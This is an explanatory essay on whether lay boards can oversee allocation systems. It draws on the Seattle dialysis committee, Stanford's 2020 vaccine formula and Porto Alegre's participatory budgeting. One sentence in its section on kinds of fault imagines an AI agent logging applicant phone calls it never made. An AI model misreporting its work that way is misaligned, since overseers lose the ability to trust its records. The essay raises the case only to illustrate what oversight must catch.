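# Can Lay Local Boards Oversee Allocation Decisions Made by Machines?

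## What it means for a lay board to oversee an allocating machine

Public agencies, hospitals and charities use computer systems to decide, or help decide, who gets scarce things such as a donor organ or a subsidised flat. Other systems allocate burdens, such as by choosing which welfare claims an inspector will review. Some cities and organisations have set up boards of ordinary people to oversee systems like these.

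A lay board might consist of nine city residents, none trained in statistics, who meet monthly to review a system that ranks homeless people for permanent housing. Between meetings, the system might produce some 3,000 rankings. The board would have two hours to review the system's work, with a summary that the housing department wrote.

The nine are a lay board, a standing group whose members serve as residents, patients or users of a service, not for their technical expertise. Each ranking is an allocation decision, a decision about who receives a scarce good, a burden, an inspection or a task. An audit is a systematic check of a system's decisions or records by someone who did not make them. The board might do an audit itself or ask someone else to.

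### Three jobs called oversight

People who want a board to "oversee" the housing system may want different things. They may want it to set the rule for who should get the first free flat, such as the person who has waited longest, the person in the worst health or the person who costs the county most while homeless. They may want it to review single decisions, for example when a woman the system ranked 2,140th asks somebody to look at her file. Or they may want it to check for patterns across many decisions, such as whether women or people under 25 get fewer flats over a year than expected given their need.

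A board that meets monthly is badly placed to review individual decisions. Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 rankings, one in a hundred, are badly wrong. If each member reads five files picked at random, 45 in all, they have about a 37 percent chance of seeing any of the 30. To raise that chance to 96 percent, the board must read 300 files, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes a file. Whoever reads a bad ranking must also recognise that it is wrong.

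A board's time is better spent looking for patterns across decisions than reviewing individual files. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, a survey centred on American local government, note that algorithms repeat the same decision steps, including any flaws, across contexts and over time. A flaw that affects one group can therefore show up in a count of outcomes even if each file looks reasonable on its own. But a count will not reveal a single disastrous error, and the person it harmed may be the only one who can point it out.

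### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation classify human supervisors by their position relative to the "loop", the machine's working cycle. A person in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect, like a caseworker who signs every ranking. A person on the loop watches the machine act on its own and can step in. A person over the loop stays out of daily operation but sets the terms on which the system runs, reviews its results, and can change those terms or end its use.

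A board that meets monthly will nearly always review allocations after they are made, because by the time it sees a ranking the flat has a tenant. The exception is a slow process that delivers its results in one batch, such as a yearly list of grants, which a board could hold back until it had voted.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction. It defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and it divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist fixes an error in one patient's report. Systemic oversight follows the system over many cases and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A monthly board belongs with the systemic and compliance layers, where overseers can work from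 aggregate figures gathered over days or weeks. However, the overseers in the paper's examples are mostly specialists, such as senior radiologists, developers and compliance officers, which leaves open whether residents can do any of this work.

### Three kinds of fault

An allocating machine can go wrong in its aim, its estimates or its conduct, and a board that is good at finding one kind of fault may be very bad at finding another.

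A fault in the aim means that the machine pursues a goal the people affected would reject, such as housing the costliest people first when residents want the most endangered housed first. Levy and colleagues describe a possible case, the Silicon Valley Triage Tool in Santa Clara County, California. It uses data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will become heavy users of costly public services in the next year, so that the county can offer them permanent housing and save money. Its target variable, the quantity it is built to predict, is cost. Levy and colleagues grant that this may be defensible, because high cost may go with high need and the savings could pay for other help. But young people who cost little now may suffer more, and cost more, over a lifetime. Women, immigrants and minorities may also run up lower bills for reasons unrelated to their need for a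 home. Even a perfect forecast of cost would not settle whether cost is the right target.

A fault in the estimate means the goal is acceptable but the predictions or data are wrong. For example, a system meant to find the sickest applicants might count hospital visits and miss everyone who uses a clinic across the county line.

A fault in conduct means the machine breaks its instructions, cheats or hides what it did. For example, an AI agent told to phone each applicant before closing a file might close the files and log calls it never made.

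An aim can be hard to tell apart from an estimate. A department may say that it wants to house the neediest people and then predict cost because it already has cost data. It will probably call the gap between need and cost a measurement problem. But the gap is a fault in the aim, because the machine allocates housing by whatever its target variable measures.

On the face of it, lay people should be best at judging a system's aims, because the dispute is about values and the evidence is a sentence or two describing what the system predicts. To find faults in its estimates, someone must compare predictions with what later happened, which takes data and some statistics. Finding faults in its conduct requires records that the machine cannot alter.

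### Why the overseer knows less

The housing department knows how its system works, and the company that sold the system knows more. The board relies on what they tell it. This is information asymmetry, in which the overseen party knows things that the overseer needs to know and cannot easily find out.

Economists study this situation as the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder, hands a task to an agent, such as a manager, whose interests differ from the principal's and who knows more about the work. The problem requires both differences, because a principal could trust an agent who wanted exactly the same things and could police one whose work it could fully see. The theory distinguishes hidden information, such as a vendor's own tests showing poor accuracy for young applicants, from hidden action, such as a department skipping the yearly data check. A principal can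 pay for monitoring or tie rewards to results, but both cost money, so it will normally stop short of full supervision and accept some loss.

Suppose a proper data check costs the department an amount *c*. Let *q* be the probability that the board discovers a skipped check, and *F* the harm to the department from discovery, whether in money, trouble or embarrassment. A department that looked only to its own interest would do the check when *q* × *F* is at least *c*. If the board's chance of discovery is 37 percent, *F* has to be at least about 2.7 times *c*. If the board has only advisory power, meaning that it has a right to be heard but no one has to follow its advice, *F* may be close to zero. Raising the chance of discovery will then hardly change what the department does.

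Real chains of delegation are longer than this. Residents elect a council, the council funds a department, the department hires a vendor, and the vendor builds a system that acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) also treats delegation to AI systems as a principal–agent problem, with costs that arise along the chain. The theory fits faults in the estimate less well, because often nobody in the chain has noticed the error, so nobody is hiding it.

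Expertise alone does not cure the asymmetry. In 2018 New York City convened a task force on automated decision systems, made up of specialists from universities, industry, civil society and city agencies. Levy and colleagues recount that the task force spent its first several months failing to agree on what counted as such a system, and that members debated whether an Excel spreadsheet might qualify. The city was reluctant to give them data on the algorithms it was using, so the argument stayed abstract.

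### How outsiders become insiders

A board may have the facts and still fail to speak up. One reason is capture, the process by which an overseer comes to serve the body it oversees, through appointment, dependence or habit. The classic account of how an organisation captures its overseers is the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created this federal corporation in 1933 to build dams, sell power and develop a poor region, and the Authority emphasised that it worked through local institutions.

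Selznick called the process co-optation. *Philip Selznick* (Betz, 1964) quotes the book's definition, in which an organisation absorbs new people into its leadership or policy-making as "a means of averting threats to its stability or existence". Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, which gives outsiders seats and a share of public responsibility but little power, from informal co-optation, which gives real power to a group strong enough to harm the organisation. In the Tennessee Valley, the established farm interests gained real power and shifted the Authority's agricultural programme in their favour.

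Both kinds of co-optation threaten a lay board. If the housing department picks the members, writes the agenda and supplies the only staff, the nine residents may be formally co-opted in Selznick's sense, even if no one acts in bad faith. Their presence would then make the system look legitimate. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), which builds on Selznick, similarly describes co-optation as an invitation to share power that signals legitimacy but leaves entrenched power in place. Informal co-optation would let well-connected residents steer the system towards people like themselves. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* offers some statistical support for that worry. It uses five years of performance data from 500 organisations and concludes that outside partners can tilt an organisation towards its better-off clients.

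Sherry Arnstein, who had been chief adviser on citizen participation to the federal Model Cities programme for poor neighbourhoods, looked at the same bargain from the residents' side. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked forms of participation by how much power citizens hold over the result. The ladder has eight rungs:

| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's verdict |
|---|---|
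| Manipulation, therapy | Non-participation: officials "educate" or "cure" the citizens |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism: citizens hear and speak, and officials decide |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power: citizens bargain, hold most of the votes or run the programme |

Rubber-stamp advisory committees sit on the bottom rung. Placation, the fifth rung, covers boards where a few hand-picked poor members answer to no constituency and the usual elite can leave them "outvoted and outfoxed". The ordinary American citizen advisory board can hardly rank higher because of how it is designed. *Repurposing Citizen Advisory Bodies* (2024) defines such boards as advisory to policy makers, without legislative or quasi-judicial authority and "not in an oversight position over functions or administrative staff".

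One of Arnstein's cases concerns a small allocation decision. At a Model Cities meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents spent an hour discussing where to put six small playgrounds in a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. Several black representatives pointed out that the plan put four in the white district and two in the black one. A city official responded with a long technical explanation of costs per square foot and available property, which most of the residents clearly did not follow. The residents endorsed the plan, although federal observers in the room could see that the budget allowed a fairer split. The residents had noticed the fault in the outcome without expert help, but they had no way to test the official's excuse for it.

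In Philadelphia, by contrast, residents refused to endorse the city's application of more than 400 pages until they had time to rewrite the part on participation. They won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for their own planners and organisers. No plan could go to the city council until they had reviewed it and settled any differences. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of those the residents' anger had forced the city to negotiate.

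Arnstein meant the ladder to provoke, and she admitted that it treats the powerful and the powerless as uniform groups, though neither is. It also measures only power, so a board could reach the top rung and still be unable to tell whether a forecast is any good.

### Four conditions

To oversee a machine meaningfully, a board must be able to see, understand and act, and it must be independent. Gaube and colleagues set out conditions close to the first three. They ask whether overseers have the right information, can detect and correctly interpret the relevant cues in it, and are able to intervene, and whether a workable intervention exists.

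To see how the system allocates housing, the housing board needs the rule, the outcomes by group and access to individual files. New York's task force failed at this step. To understand that material, board members need it in a form that lets them tell a good explanation from a bad one, which the residents of Providence lacked. To act, the board needs more than a hearing. The strongest form of action is stopping power, the legal right to block, suspend or end the use of a system. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. A purely advisory board that "approved" a harmful system would be in that position.

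Their list has no separate entry for independence; that requirement comes from Selznick and Arnstein. A board's independence depends on who appoints its members, who can remove them, and whose staff and money they rely on. Arnstein cites a federal staff study of Model Cities that found residents who attended three to five meetings a week but did not know they could refuse technical help from city employees they distrusted.

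### The case for and the case against

Legitimacy is the main argument for lay boards. Deciding who should get the first vacant flat is a political choice, like deciding who should pay more tax, and the people who live with the result have a claim to be consulted. The claim is stronger because, as Levy and colleagues point out, local algorithms fall most heavily on poor people and people of color, often without notice or any chance to opt out. Automation can also make consultation easier, because somebody has to write down exactly what counts, which gives residents a definite rule to dispute.

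Residents also know about effects that professionals miss. Arnstein reports that Model Cities planners in Denver correctly saw that local shopkeepers overcharged, but wrongly assumed that the neighbourhood needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shops gave credit and advice and were often the only place to cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

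But lay boards lack expertise and time, and the volume of decisions is large. Gaube and colleagues argue that overseers increasingly need technical skills specific to AI, including a grasp of how models err, and that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact. Nine people with two hours a month cannot keep up with 3,000 decisions, and tired people reading a tidy summary are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The nine will not be typical, either. *Engaging patients to improve quality of care*, a systematic review of patient involvement, lists self-selection among the obstacles because those who come forward tend to be confident, with fewer symptoms or fewer family duties. The Model Cities study likewise found that participants came more from the upwardly mobile working class than from the unemployed or the very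 poor.

Police Chief Magazine's *Citizen Advisory Boards in Contemporary Practice* maintains that a citizen board must not make policy, because police leaders cannot transfer their administrative and legal responsibilities to it. This objection has some force against a board that writes the housing rule, since the department would answer in court for a choice it had not made. It has less force against a board that can only suspend a system, though during a suspension caseworkers must rank 3,000 people a month by hand or leave flats empty.

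## Hospital committees that ration care, from Seattle to Stanford

Lay people were rationing hospital treatment long before hospitals had software to do it. In the summer of 1961, seven Seattle residents began meeting to decide which patients with kidney failure would get long-term dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood. The patients they turned down could expect to die within weeks.

Before 1960, connecting a patient to a dialysis machine destroyed an artery and a vein each time, so doctors used the machines only for people whose kidneys would probably recover. That year Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, thought of a U-shaped tube that could stay in a patient's forearm, so that nurses could connect the machine repeatedly. The university's hospital refused to start more patients on the treatment. In Healio's *Seattle nephrologist and dialysis pioneer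 Christopher R. Blagg, MD, FRCP, dies* (2022), Blagg, who later ran the city's kidney centre, says the hospital feared that the state would have to go on paying if Scribner's federal grant ended. Scribner turned to the county medical society, and in January 1962 the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened with three beds in the basement of a nurses' residence.

### How the Seattle committee worked

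Doctors elsewhere were already begging Scribner's team to take their patients. In the *Life* magazine article that made the committee famous, Alexander (1962) reported that the team responded by proposing two rounds of screening. A board of physicians would remove anyone medically or psychiatrically unsuitable, and a lay committee would choose among the rest. The trustees of the King County Medical Society appointed both bodies.

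The lay body, called the Admissions and Policies Committee, had seven unpaid members: a lawyer (the chair), a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The surgeon told Alexander that he served as a citizen and not as a doctor, so the seven come close to being a lay board, although a doctors' association had picked them. Mary Fite, the housewife, recalled thirty years later in the Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death* that Scribner had asked her to join.

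Two kidney specialists briefed the members at their first meeting and offered to attend later ones as advisers. They said there were no guidelines, but they recommended refusing all children and everyone over 45. Their reasons were mostly medical. Older patients tended to develop other serious illnesses, and nobody knew whether a child on the restricted diet would grow. But the specialists also thought it would be a mistake to accept children and then have to refuse parents with children of their own. That is a view about whose life should come first, the question the committee was there to answer. The members heard it from their medical advisers along with the medical facts.

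The members adopted the age limit and added a rule that only residents of Washington state could apply, because state taxes had helped pay for the research. According to Alexander, these rules raised an eligible patient's chance of a place from one in 50 to about one in four. The members also voted to keep their own names secret, and later decided not to learn the patients' names. The surgeon said they had seriously discussed drawing straws. To compare candidates, they agreed to weigh age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential, along with the names of people who could vouch for the patient.

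Alexander pieced together one meeting from the members' memories. The doctors had sent five candidates for the centre's two places, and none of the five could survive until another treatment centre opened. The banker began with a housewife from Walla Walla whose husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle. Fite pointed out that if the committee wanted people who could be of most service to society, a chemist and an accountant had the best education. In *What Scribner Wrought*, a legal history of dialysis, Sanford adds the banker's reply that both men had provided for their families and their deaths would burden nobody.

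The surgeon liked a small businessman whose doctor had mentioned his church work, because the work suggested he had the strength of character needed for the treatment. The lawyer said this strength would also help him endure a lingering death. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a young widow with six, which was a reason to choose an aircraft worker who had six children. After an hour and a half, the committee chose the aircraft worker and the businessman.

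The members had a list of factors but no weights for them, so the same fact could count for or against a candidate. A man's savings showed that he was prudent, but also that his family could manage without him. Alexander concluded that a future candidate would do well to father a great many children, throw away all his money and fall ill when few others were dying of the same disease.

### Few cases and thin files

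The committee could spend about 18 minutes on each candidate in that meeting because it had so few. Blagg wrote that 30 people applied in the centre's first 13 months. Medical screening ruled out 13, and the committee accepted ten of the remaining 17. The other seven died. In University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*, Blagg estimates that the committee considered 80 medically suitable cases between 1962 and 1967, little more than one a month, and accepted 60. At 18 minutes each, the imagined housing system's 3,000 monthly rankings would take 900 hours.

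Access to treatment also depended on money. A year's treatment cost about $15,000, and Sanford, citing a 1965 television documentary, reports that the centre expected patients to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. The small town of Shelton held pancake breakfasts and bake sales to raise the money for a young milkman, who got a place. A war veteran withdrew his application because he did not want his neighbours' charity.

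Several members worried about how little they knew. Each file came from the patient's own physician. The state official told Alexander that this physician was in no position to ask awkward questions when the answers might lose his patient a place. Some physicians also wrote better than others. Fite wished she could meet the patients, because it was hard to judge from a sheet of paper whether a man could stand the treatment. The committee agreed to take on a social worker, a vocational counsellor and a psychiatrist, but Alexander thought the members would then depend on their staff's reports, and the staff might in effect be making the choice.

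In 1963 one patient, a middle-aged Asian-American man whom the committee had refused because of his age, came to a meeting with his lawyer. John Darrah, the minister, told the Los Angeles Times that the members were so shaken that they bent the age rule and accepted him. They never met another candidate face to face. The man benefited greatly from being able to find the committee and plead with it, but the secrecy that protected its members denied most patients that chance.

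### What critics said, and how the choosing ended

The *Life* article started a public argument that scholars have since called the birth of bioethics. Sanford describes an influential 1967 law review article in which David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused such committees of judging people by middle-class suburban values. The Pacific Northwest, they wrote, was no place for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys", meaning a gifted person who lived oddly and alone. They granted that wide discretion might have been acceptable while dialysis was experimental, but argued that after that, justice required an open and fair procedure. They did not know which procedure was best, but they preferred almost any to improvised comparisons of people's worth. They cited American shipwreck cases, in which courts and commentators had suggested that the people in an overloaded lifeboat should draw lots.

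Darrah conceded part of this in 1991. The Los Angeles Times reported that later scrutiny by doctors and ethicists had shown that middle-aged, middle-class white men had the best chance of a place. Darrah said the members were never conscious of such a bias but that, given who they were, "of course we would tend in that direction". Some of the imbalance probably arose because cost and medical screening had shaped the list of candidates before the committee met.

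Seattle therefore fits poorly with the idea that lay people are best at judging aims. The committee members set the aim, and many outsiders rejected it once they learned of it. But the seven members were a poor sample of the public because a medical society had picked them, and because they met in secret, outsiders could not see their criteria and object to them. Blagg defended the committee by arguing that with so little money and so few machines, somebody had to choose. This answers critics who wanted no choosing at all, but not Sanders and Dukeminier, because the committee could have run a lottery.

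Seattle residents responded to the publicity by raising money for more machines. According to Sanford, the committee stopped selecting patients in 1971, when state funds, private insurance and donations could pay for every medically eligible patient whom doctors referred. In October 1972 President Nixon signed a law that extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, to most Americans with permanent kidney failure. The law removed the main reason for such committees across the country.

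It also changed who counted as a suitable patient. Once machines were plentiful, doctors treated children, old people and patients with other serious illnesses, all of whom the early screening would have excluded. The federal programme grew from about 16,000 patients and $229 million in 1974 to 437,000 patients and $23.9 billion in 2007. Better treatment may explain part of the change, but some of what the doctors had called medical unsuitability was rationing, and the lay committee never saw those cases.

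### From deciding to advising

Hospitals kept the idea of a committee but gave it a different job. Baylor College of Medicine's *The evolution of medical ethics committees* estimates that one percent of hospitals had an ethics committee in the early 1980s and more than 90 percent did by the end of the century. Much of the growth followed court cases about ending life support, such as those of Karen Ann Quinlan and Nancy Cruzan. The organisation that accredits American hospitals now requires each to have some means of ethics review.

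These committees help write hospital policy, teach staff about ethics and advise on individual cases, such as a dispute between a doctor and a family over a ventilator. They no longer decide who gets treatment. They normally take up a case when somebody brings it to them. They might never review a formula that moves a thousand people down a list, because none of those people may know it happened.

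The people on the committees changed as well. According to Baylor College of Medicine, hospitals used to rely on volunteers trained in medicine, nursing, chaplaincy or social work whom an administrator considered good people. More hospitals now hire professional ethicists with advanced degrees or fellowships, and the growing programmes keep consultants on call day and night. A modern ethics service may well give better advice than Seattle's banker and labour leader could, but it is not a lay board, and the hospital appoints its members and often pays them.

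Ethicists did take one firm lesson from Seattle, which was not to rank patients by their overall worth to society. Sanford describes draft guidance from 2009 in which an ethics subcommittee of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, rejected any such ranking for deciding who should get a ventilator in a severe influenza pandemic. The subcommittee did not rule out the narrower idea of favouring people whose work will save others, though it treated this as highly controversial. The same idea is the usual argument for vaccinating health workers early. The subcommittee also wanted the community to help set the criteria, and wanted the criteria to be public.

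### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a hospital system in California, used a formula to rank employees for its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. People had written the formula's rules by hand, without using machine learning, although the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, lists the case under that category.

Stanford Medicine's algorithm gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, and those with the highest scores were first in line for the vaccine. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reports that a slide from the hospital listed the inputs. According to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, employees earned points for being 65 and older or 25 and younger, for their jobs, and under guidelines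 from the state health department. The job points depended on how common Covid-19 was in a person's role and department, the share of tests there that were positive, and the share of the hospital's tests that went to people in that role. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) found two of these measures oddly similar and questioned whether the number of tests reflected anyone's actual risk.

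Stanford had about 1,300 residents and fellows (doctors still in training), many of whom treated Covid-19 patients. Seven of them, about half of one percent, were among the first 5,000 people chosen for vaccination, according to a letter from the council of chief residents. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, in effect confirmed this when she wrote that "essentially none" had been in the first wave.

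Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) describes an email in which a chief resident passed on the leaders' explanation. Residents are young, and they had no assigned "location" to enter in the calculation because they rotate between units. Most of them would have been slightly too old for the points that went to the youngest staff and decades too young for the points that went to the oldest. Meanwhile, some senior doctors who had been seeing patients by video from home got places, as did a nurse who worked on elective operations, for which the hospital tested every patient beforehand. Mary Hawn, who chaired the surgery department, asked colleagues on the list to bring a resident to take the vaccine in their place.

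### An aim and an estimate, both wrong

Even a designer who wanted to rank staff purely by their exposure to the virus would have misestimated the residents' exposure, because the data did not show where the residents worked.

Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, point out that the designers had to choose between preventing deaths and preventing infections, and that the formula, which gave weight to age, seems to have favoured preventing deaths. A worker's risk of dying is the chance of infection multiplied by the chance that an infection kills. For example, if infection kills one in 100 people aged 68 and one in 10,000 aged 29, a formula meant only to prevent deaths among staff should put a 29-year-old doctor on a Covid ward ahead of a 68-year-old at home only when the younger doctor is more than 100 times as likely to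 catch the virus. A formula meant to prevent infections should do so whenever the younger doctor is more likely to catch it.

Experts disagreed about where the mistake lay. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that the designers had failed to account for older staff who were not treating Covid-19 patients, which would be a fault in the estimate. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in health algorithms, thought the design gave too much weight to people likely to become seriously ill and too little to people likely to be infected, which is closer to a fault in the aim.

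Obermeyer's reading fits the purpose of the scheme better. Hospital workers got the vaccine before the public largely because patients needed them on the wards, and a formula that ranks them by their own risk of dying does not account for that. Sharif Vakili, a resident, told The Stanford Daily that a hospital administrator was no more likely to catch the virus than a supermarket cashier, and that putting some administrators and senior faculty first was reckless for society. Stanford's chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, replied to the residents that their low priority "was not the intent at all". That was no doubt true, but the ranking followed what the formula measured, as it did with the Californian housing tool that predicted cost. Leonard mentioned only age, and it is hard to say how much of the damage came from that and how much from the missing location, because Stanford declined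 to discuss the formula in detail.

National experts made a similar mistake with more time and more advice. *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* (Parker, Persad and Peek, 2022) examines the federal advisory committee that recommended who in the United States should get the vaccine first. The committee's three principles were to maximise benefits, promote justice and reduce health inequities. Parker and colleagues argue that its protocol contradicted them, for instance by giving priority to too broad a class of health workers. They think more rigorous empirical work might have prevented the errors. A board of hospital staff would have had little reason to object to the broad priority for health workers, since its members gained from it.

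### Who noticed, and how fast

The residents made the error public. They could spot it without statistics because they knew who was working on the Covid wards and could see who was on the list. Their council sent its letter on Thursday 17 December. On Friday morning, as Stanford gave its first injections, at least a hundred residents and fellows protested at the hospital, and the leadership apologised that day. By Friday evening Stanford had dropped its order of priority, and staff queued for injections until the doses ran out. One resident called it a free-for-all. By Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine. Stanford then asked departments to name the people at highest risk.

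Accounts differ on whether the leaders had noticed the error earlier. In their letter, quoted in NHPR's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020), the chief residents wrote that the leadership had identified the error on Tuesday and decided not to revise the list before Friday. Sehgal declined to tell The Stanford Daily whether that was true. He said that the lists were drafts for review, that staff took them as final once they were out, and that the hospital began correcting course on Thursday morning. A neurology resident wrote in an email to NPR, whose report NHPR republished, that people had reviewed the results several times. The leaders admitted in their apology that they "should have acted more swiftly", which fits the residents' version slightly better than Sehgal's but does not prove it.

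Karen Hao, who covered the story for MIT Technology Review, told Marketplace in *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that no residents had taken part in the decision and that staff had no way to give feedback once the formula was in use. The residents also had no power to stop its use, but they could put pressure on the hospital because there were many of them, the public sympathized with them, and the hospital was asking them that week to volunteer for intensive care. Few people on a waiting list for housing or welfare could put that kind of pressure on an agency, and most would not see enough of the list to know they had reason to.

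### Would a trial run have caught it?

Beam told Ross and Brodwin that a simple test would have exposed the error. Stanford could have emailed its staff, asked them to enter their job, age and level of training, and looked at the result.

The numbers support Beam. Leonard wrote that the formula placed most residents and fellows within the first 10,000 doses, which means at least 650 of the 1,300. If those 650 had been spread evenly, about 325 of them, or a quarter of all residents and fellows, would have been in the first 5,000. A tester who picked 20 residents at random would then expect to find five in the first 5,000, with only a 0.3 percent chance of finding none. With the real list, the chance of finding none was about 90 percent. So 20 names would have been enough to show that something was wrong, whereas the housing board in the earlier example could read 45 random files and still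 probably miss every bad ranking. The Stanford error was easier to find because it affected nearly everyone in a group that a tester could name.

But the test works only if the tester cuts off the list at the number of doses available. Leonard wrote that the leaders had not realised how few residents would be in the first wave, given the effect of age. Anyone who checked the top 10,000 would have found hundreds of residents and been reassured, even though few of them ranked high enough to get one of the doses Stanford actually had. Testers would also have needed scores for the whole staff to find the cut-off, because one person's score doesn't show their rank.

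The test cases would also have to come from real records. A tester who invented a typical resident would probably have entered "intensive care" as the location, and the formula might then have given a sensible score, but the real residents had nothing in that field. Planted test cases, which are made-up files with a known right answer, have the same flaw unless their writers copy the gaps in the real data.

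Somebody must also think to check whether the formula has missed a particular group. Residents were an obvious group to check, but they weren't the only one. The Los Angeles Times' *Stanford ‘neglecting its front-line workers’ in COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors say* (2020) cites a resident, who asked not to be named, as saying that the formula also passed over some critical care and infectious-disease doctors. Cleaners and food staff are even easier to forget. At the University of California's hospital in San Francisco, a panel of doctors, administrators and specialists in ethics and equity used no scoring formula and put everyone who worked in the high-risk areas, including janitors, in the same priority group. Just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated there were nurses and residents. The San Francisco rule was easier to check because a cleaner could see what it did by reading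 it, without having to run it first as with Stanford's formula.

A trial run using real staff records and the true number of doses would therefore very probably have revealed the error, but it might not have prevented the harm. If the chief residents were right about Tuesday, Stanford's leaders already had the information a trial would have given them three days before the first injection, and they released the list anyway. After the protest, Stanford set up a Vaccine Governance Committee, and Leonard wrote that the chief residents would be represented at hospital-level committee meetings. A resident at those meetings could see the next list before its release, but would still need the power to hold it back.

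## Participatory budgeting and a counting rule that residents can check

Participatory budgeting lets residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. In Porto Alegre, an industrial city of 1.3 million people in southern Brazil, residents drew up the list of public works themselves, and the city's version became a model for governments around the world. It developed after the Workers' Party, a left-wing party with roots in trade unions and neighbourhood movements, took over the mayor's office in 1989. According to *Porto Alegre* (Abers, Brandão and colleagues, 2018), the party wanted to replace a system found in many Brazilian cities, in which neighbourhood leaders gathered votes for politicians who promised them services in return, and nobody else saw the deals.

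### A year of meetings

The cycle began in March, when residents met in their neighbourhoods without city officials to collect demands. *Case Study 2*, a World Bank note by Wagle and Shah (2003), describes what followed. In April the mayor attended open assemblies in the city's 16 regions and accounted for the previous year's works. Those present elected delegates, one for every ten people at a meeting of up to 100, falling to one for every 80 at a meeting of more than 1,000. Larger meetings elected more delegates in total but fewer per person.

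From April to June the delegates learned the city's technical criteria and ranked their region's demands. A second assembly then elected two councillors from each region to a citywide budget council. From 1994, separate assemblies on five themes, such as transport and health, also elected two councillors each. The civil servants' union and a federation of neighbourhood groups had one member each, bringing the council to 44 seats.

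From July to September the council met for at least two hours a week to debate the mayor's draft budget and the criteria for dividing money between regions. The city legislature had the final vote. The council spent the rest of the year on an investment plan that listed every project with its expected cost, and on the rules for the next cycle.

This council's membership was close to that of a lay board, but it had far more time than the imagined housing board, which has two hours a month. It also drew on large assemblies. *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality* (Gonçalves, 2013) reports that attendance was below 1,000 in 1990, reached 8,000 in 1992 after the first works appeared, and passed 20,000 a year around the end of the decade. In 1998, according to Abers and colleagues, 30 percent of participants earned less than twice the minimum wage,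 compared with 11 percent of the city's population. The very poorest came less often, and the typical councillor was above the city's average in education or income.

### The paving formula

The city used points to divide each kind of investment among the regions. For street paving in 1997, each region received three weighted grades, based on how much paving it lacked, its population and how high its residents had ranked paving. Wagle and Shah reproduce the calculations for Extremo Sul, a thinly populated region with few paved streets, and Centro, the city centre.

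| Criterion | Weight | Extremo Sul | Centro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for paving | 3 | grade 4, so 12 points | grade 1, so 3 points |
| Population | 2 | grade 1, so 2 points | grade 4, so 8 points |
| Residents' priority | 3 | grade 4, so 12 points | grade 0, so 0 points |
| Total | | 26 points | 11 points |

The regions had 262 points in total. Extremo Sul had 26 of them, so it got 9.9 percent of the paving, or 1,985 metres. Centro got 4.2 percent, or 840 metres.

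Anyone who can multiply can check this, and can also see that Centro's allocation looks odd. Its need for paving was 0.14 percent, against 80.21 percent in Extremo Sul, and its residents had hardly asked for any. It still got 840 metres, mostly because 293,193 people lived there. A rule that multiplied the three grades instead of adding them would have given Centro nothing. A councillor with only school arithmetic could ask whether that would have been fairer, which depends on the rule's aim. The need figures were harder to challenge, because they depended on someone measuring the streets.

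### Following the works

Delegates and councillors also watched what happened to the money, and reported faults and delays to the mayor. The investment plan was not legally binding, but everyone in a neighbourhood could see whether the promised street had been paved, and the mayor had to face them again in April. Gonçalves suggests that participants may have favoured paving and drains partly because these works are easy to monitor.

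Their checking helped the mayor too. According to Abers and colleagues, the mayor's office had known little about how each department spent its yearly allocation. Once participants started asking about their projects, the budget office built the city's first central system for tracking spending. By the end of 2004, the city had completed 82 percent of the 5,556 projects in the plans for 1994 to 2004.

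### What changed in Brazilian cities

The share of Porto Alegre with sewers rose from 46 percent in 1989 to 85 percent. Wagle and Shah say it reached that level by 1996, while Abers and colleagues say by 2002. The number of neighbourhood associations doubled from 300 in 1988 to 600 in 2000. Economists and political scientists could not separate the effect of the assemblies from that of a new party or a bigger budget by studying one city, so they compared many.

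Gonçalves followed 3,650 areas, most of them single municipalities, from 1990 to 2004. Of these, 228 used participatory budgeting at some point. Gonçalves compared each area with itself before and after adoption, while allowing for nationwide changes, trends within each state, budget size and the mayor's party. Adoption was associated with a rise of about three percentage points in the share of the budget spent on health and sanitation, which averaged 11 percent in 1990. Total spending per person did not change. Infant deaths fell by about two per 1,000 infants.

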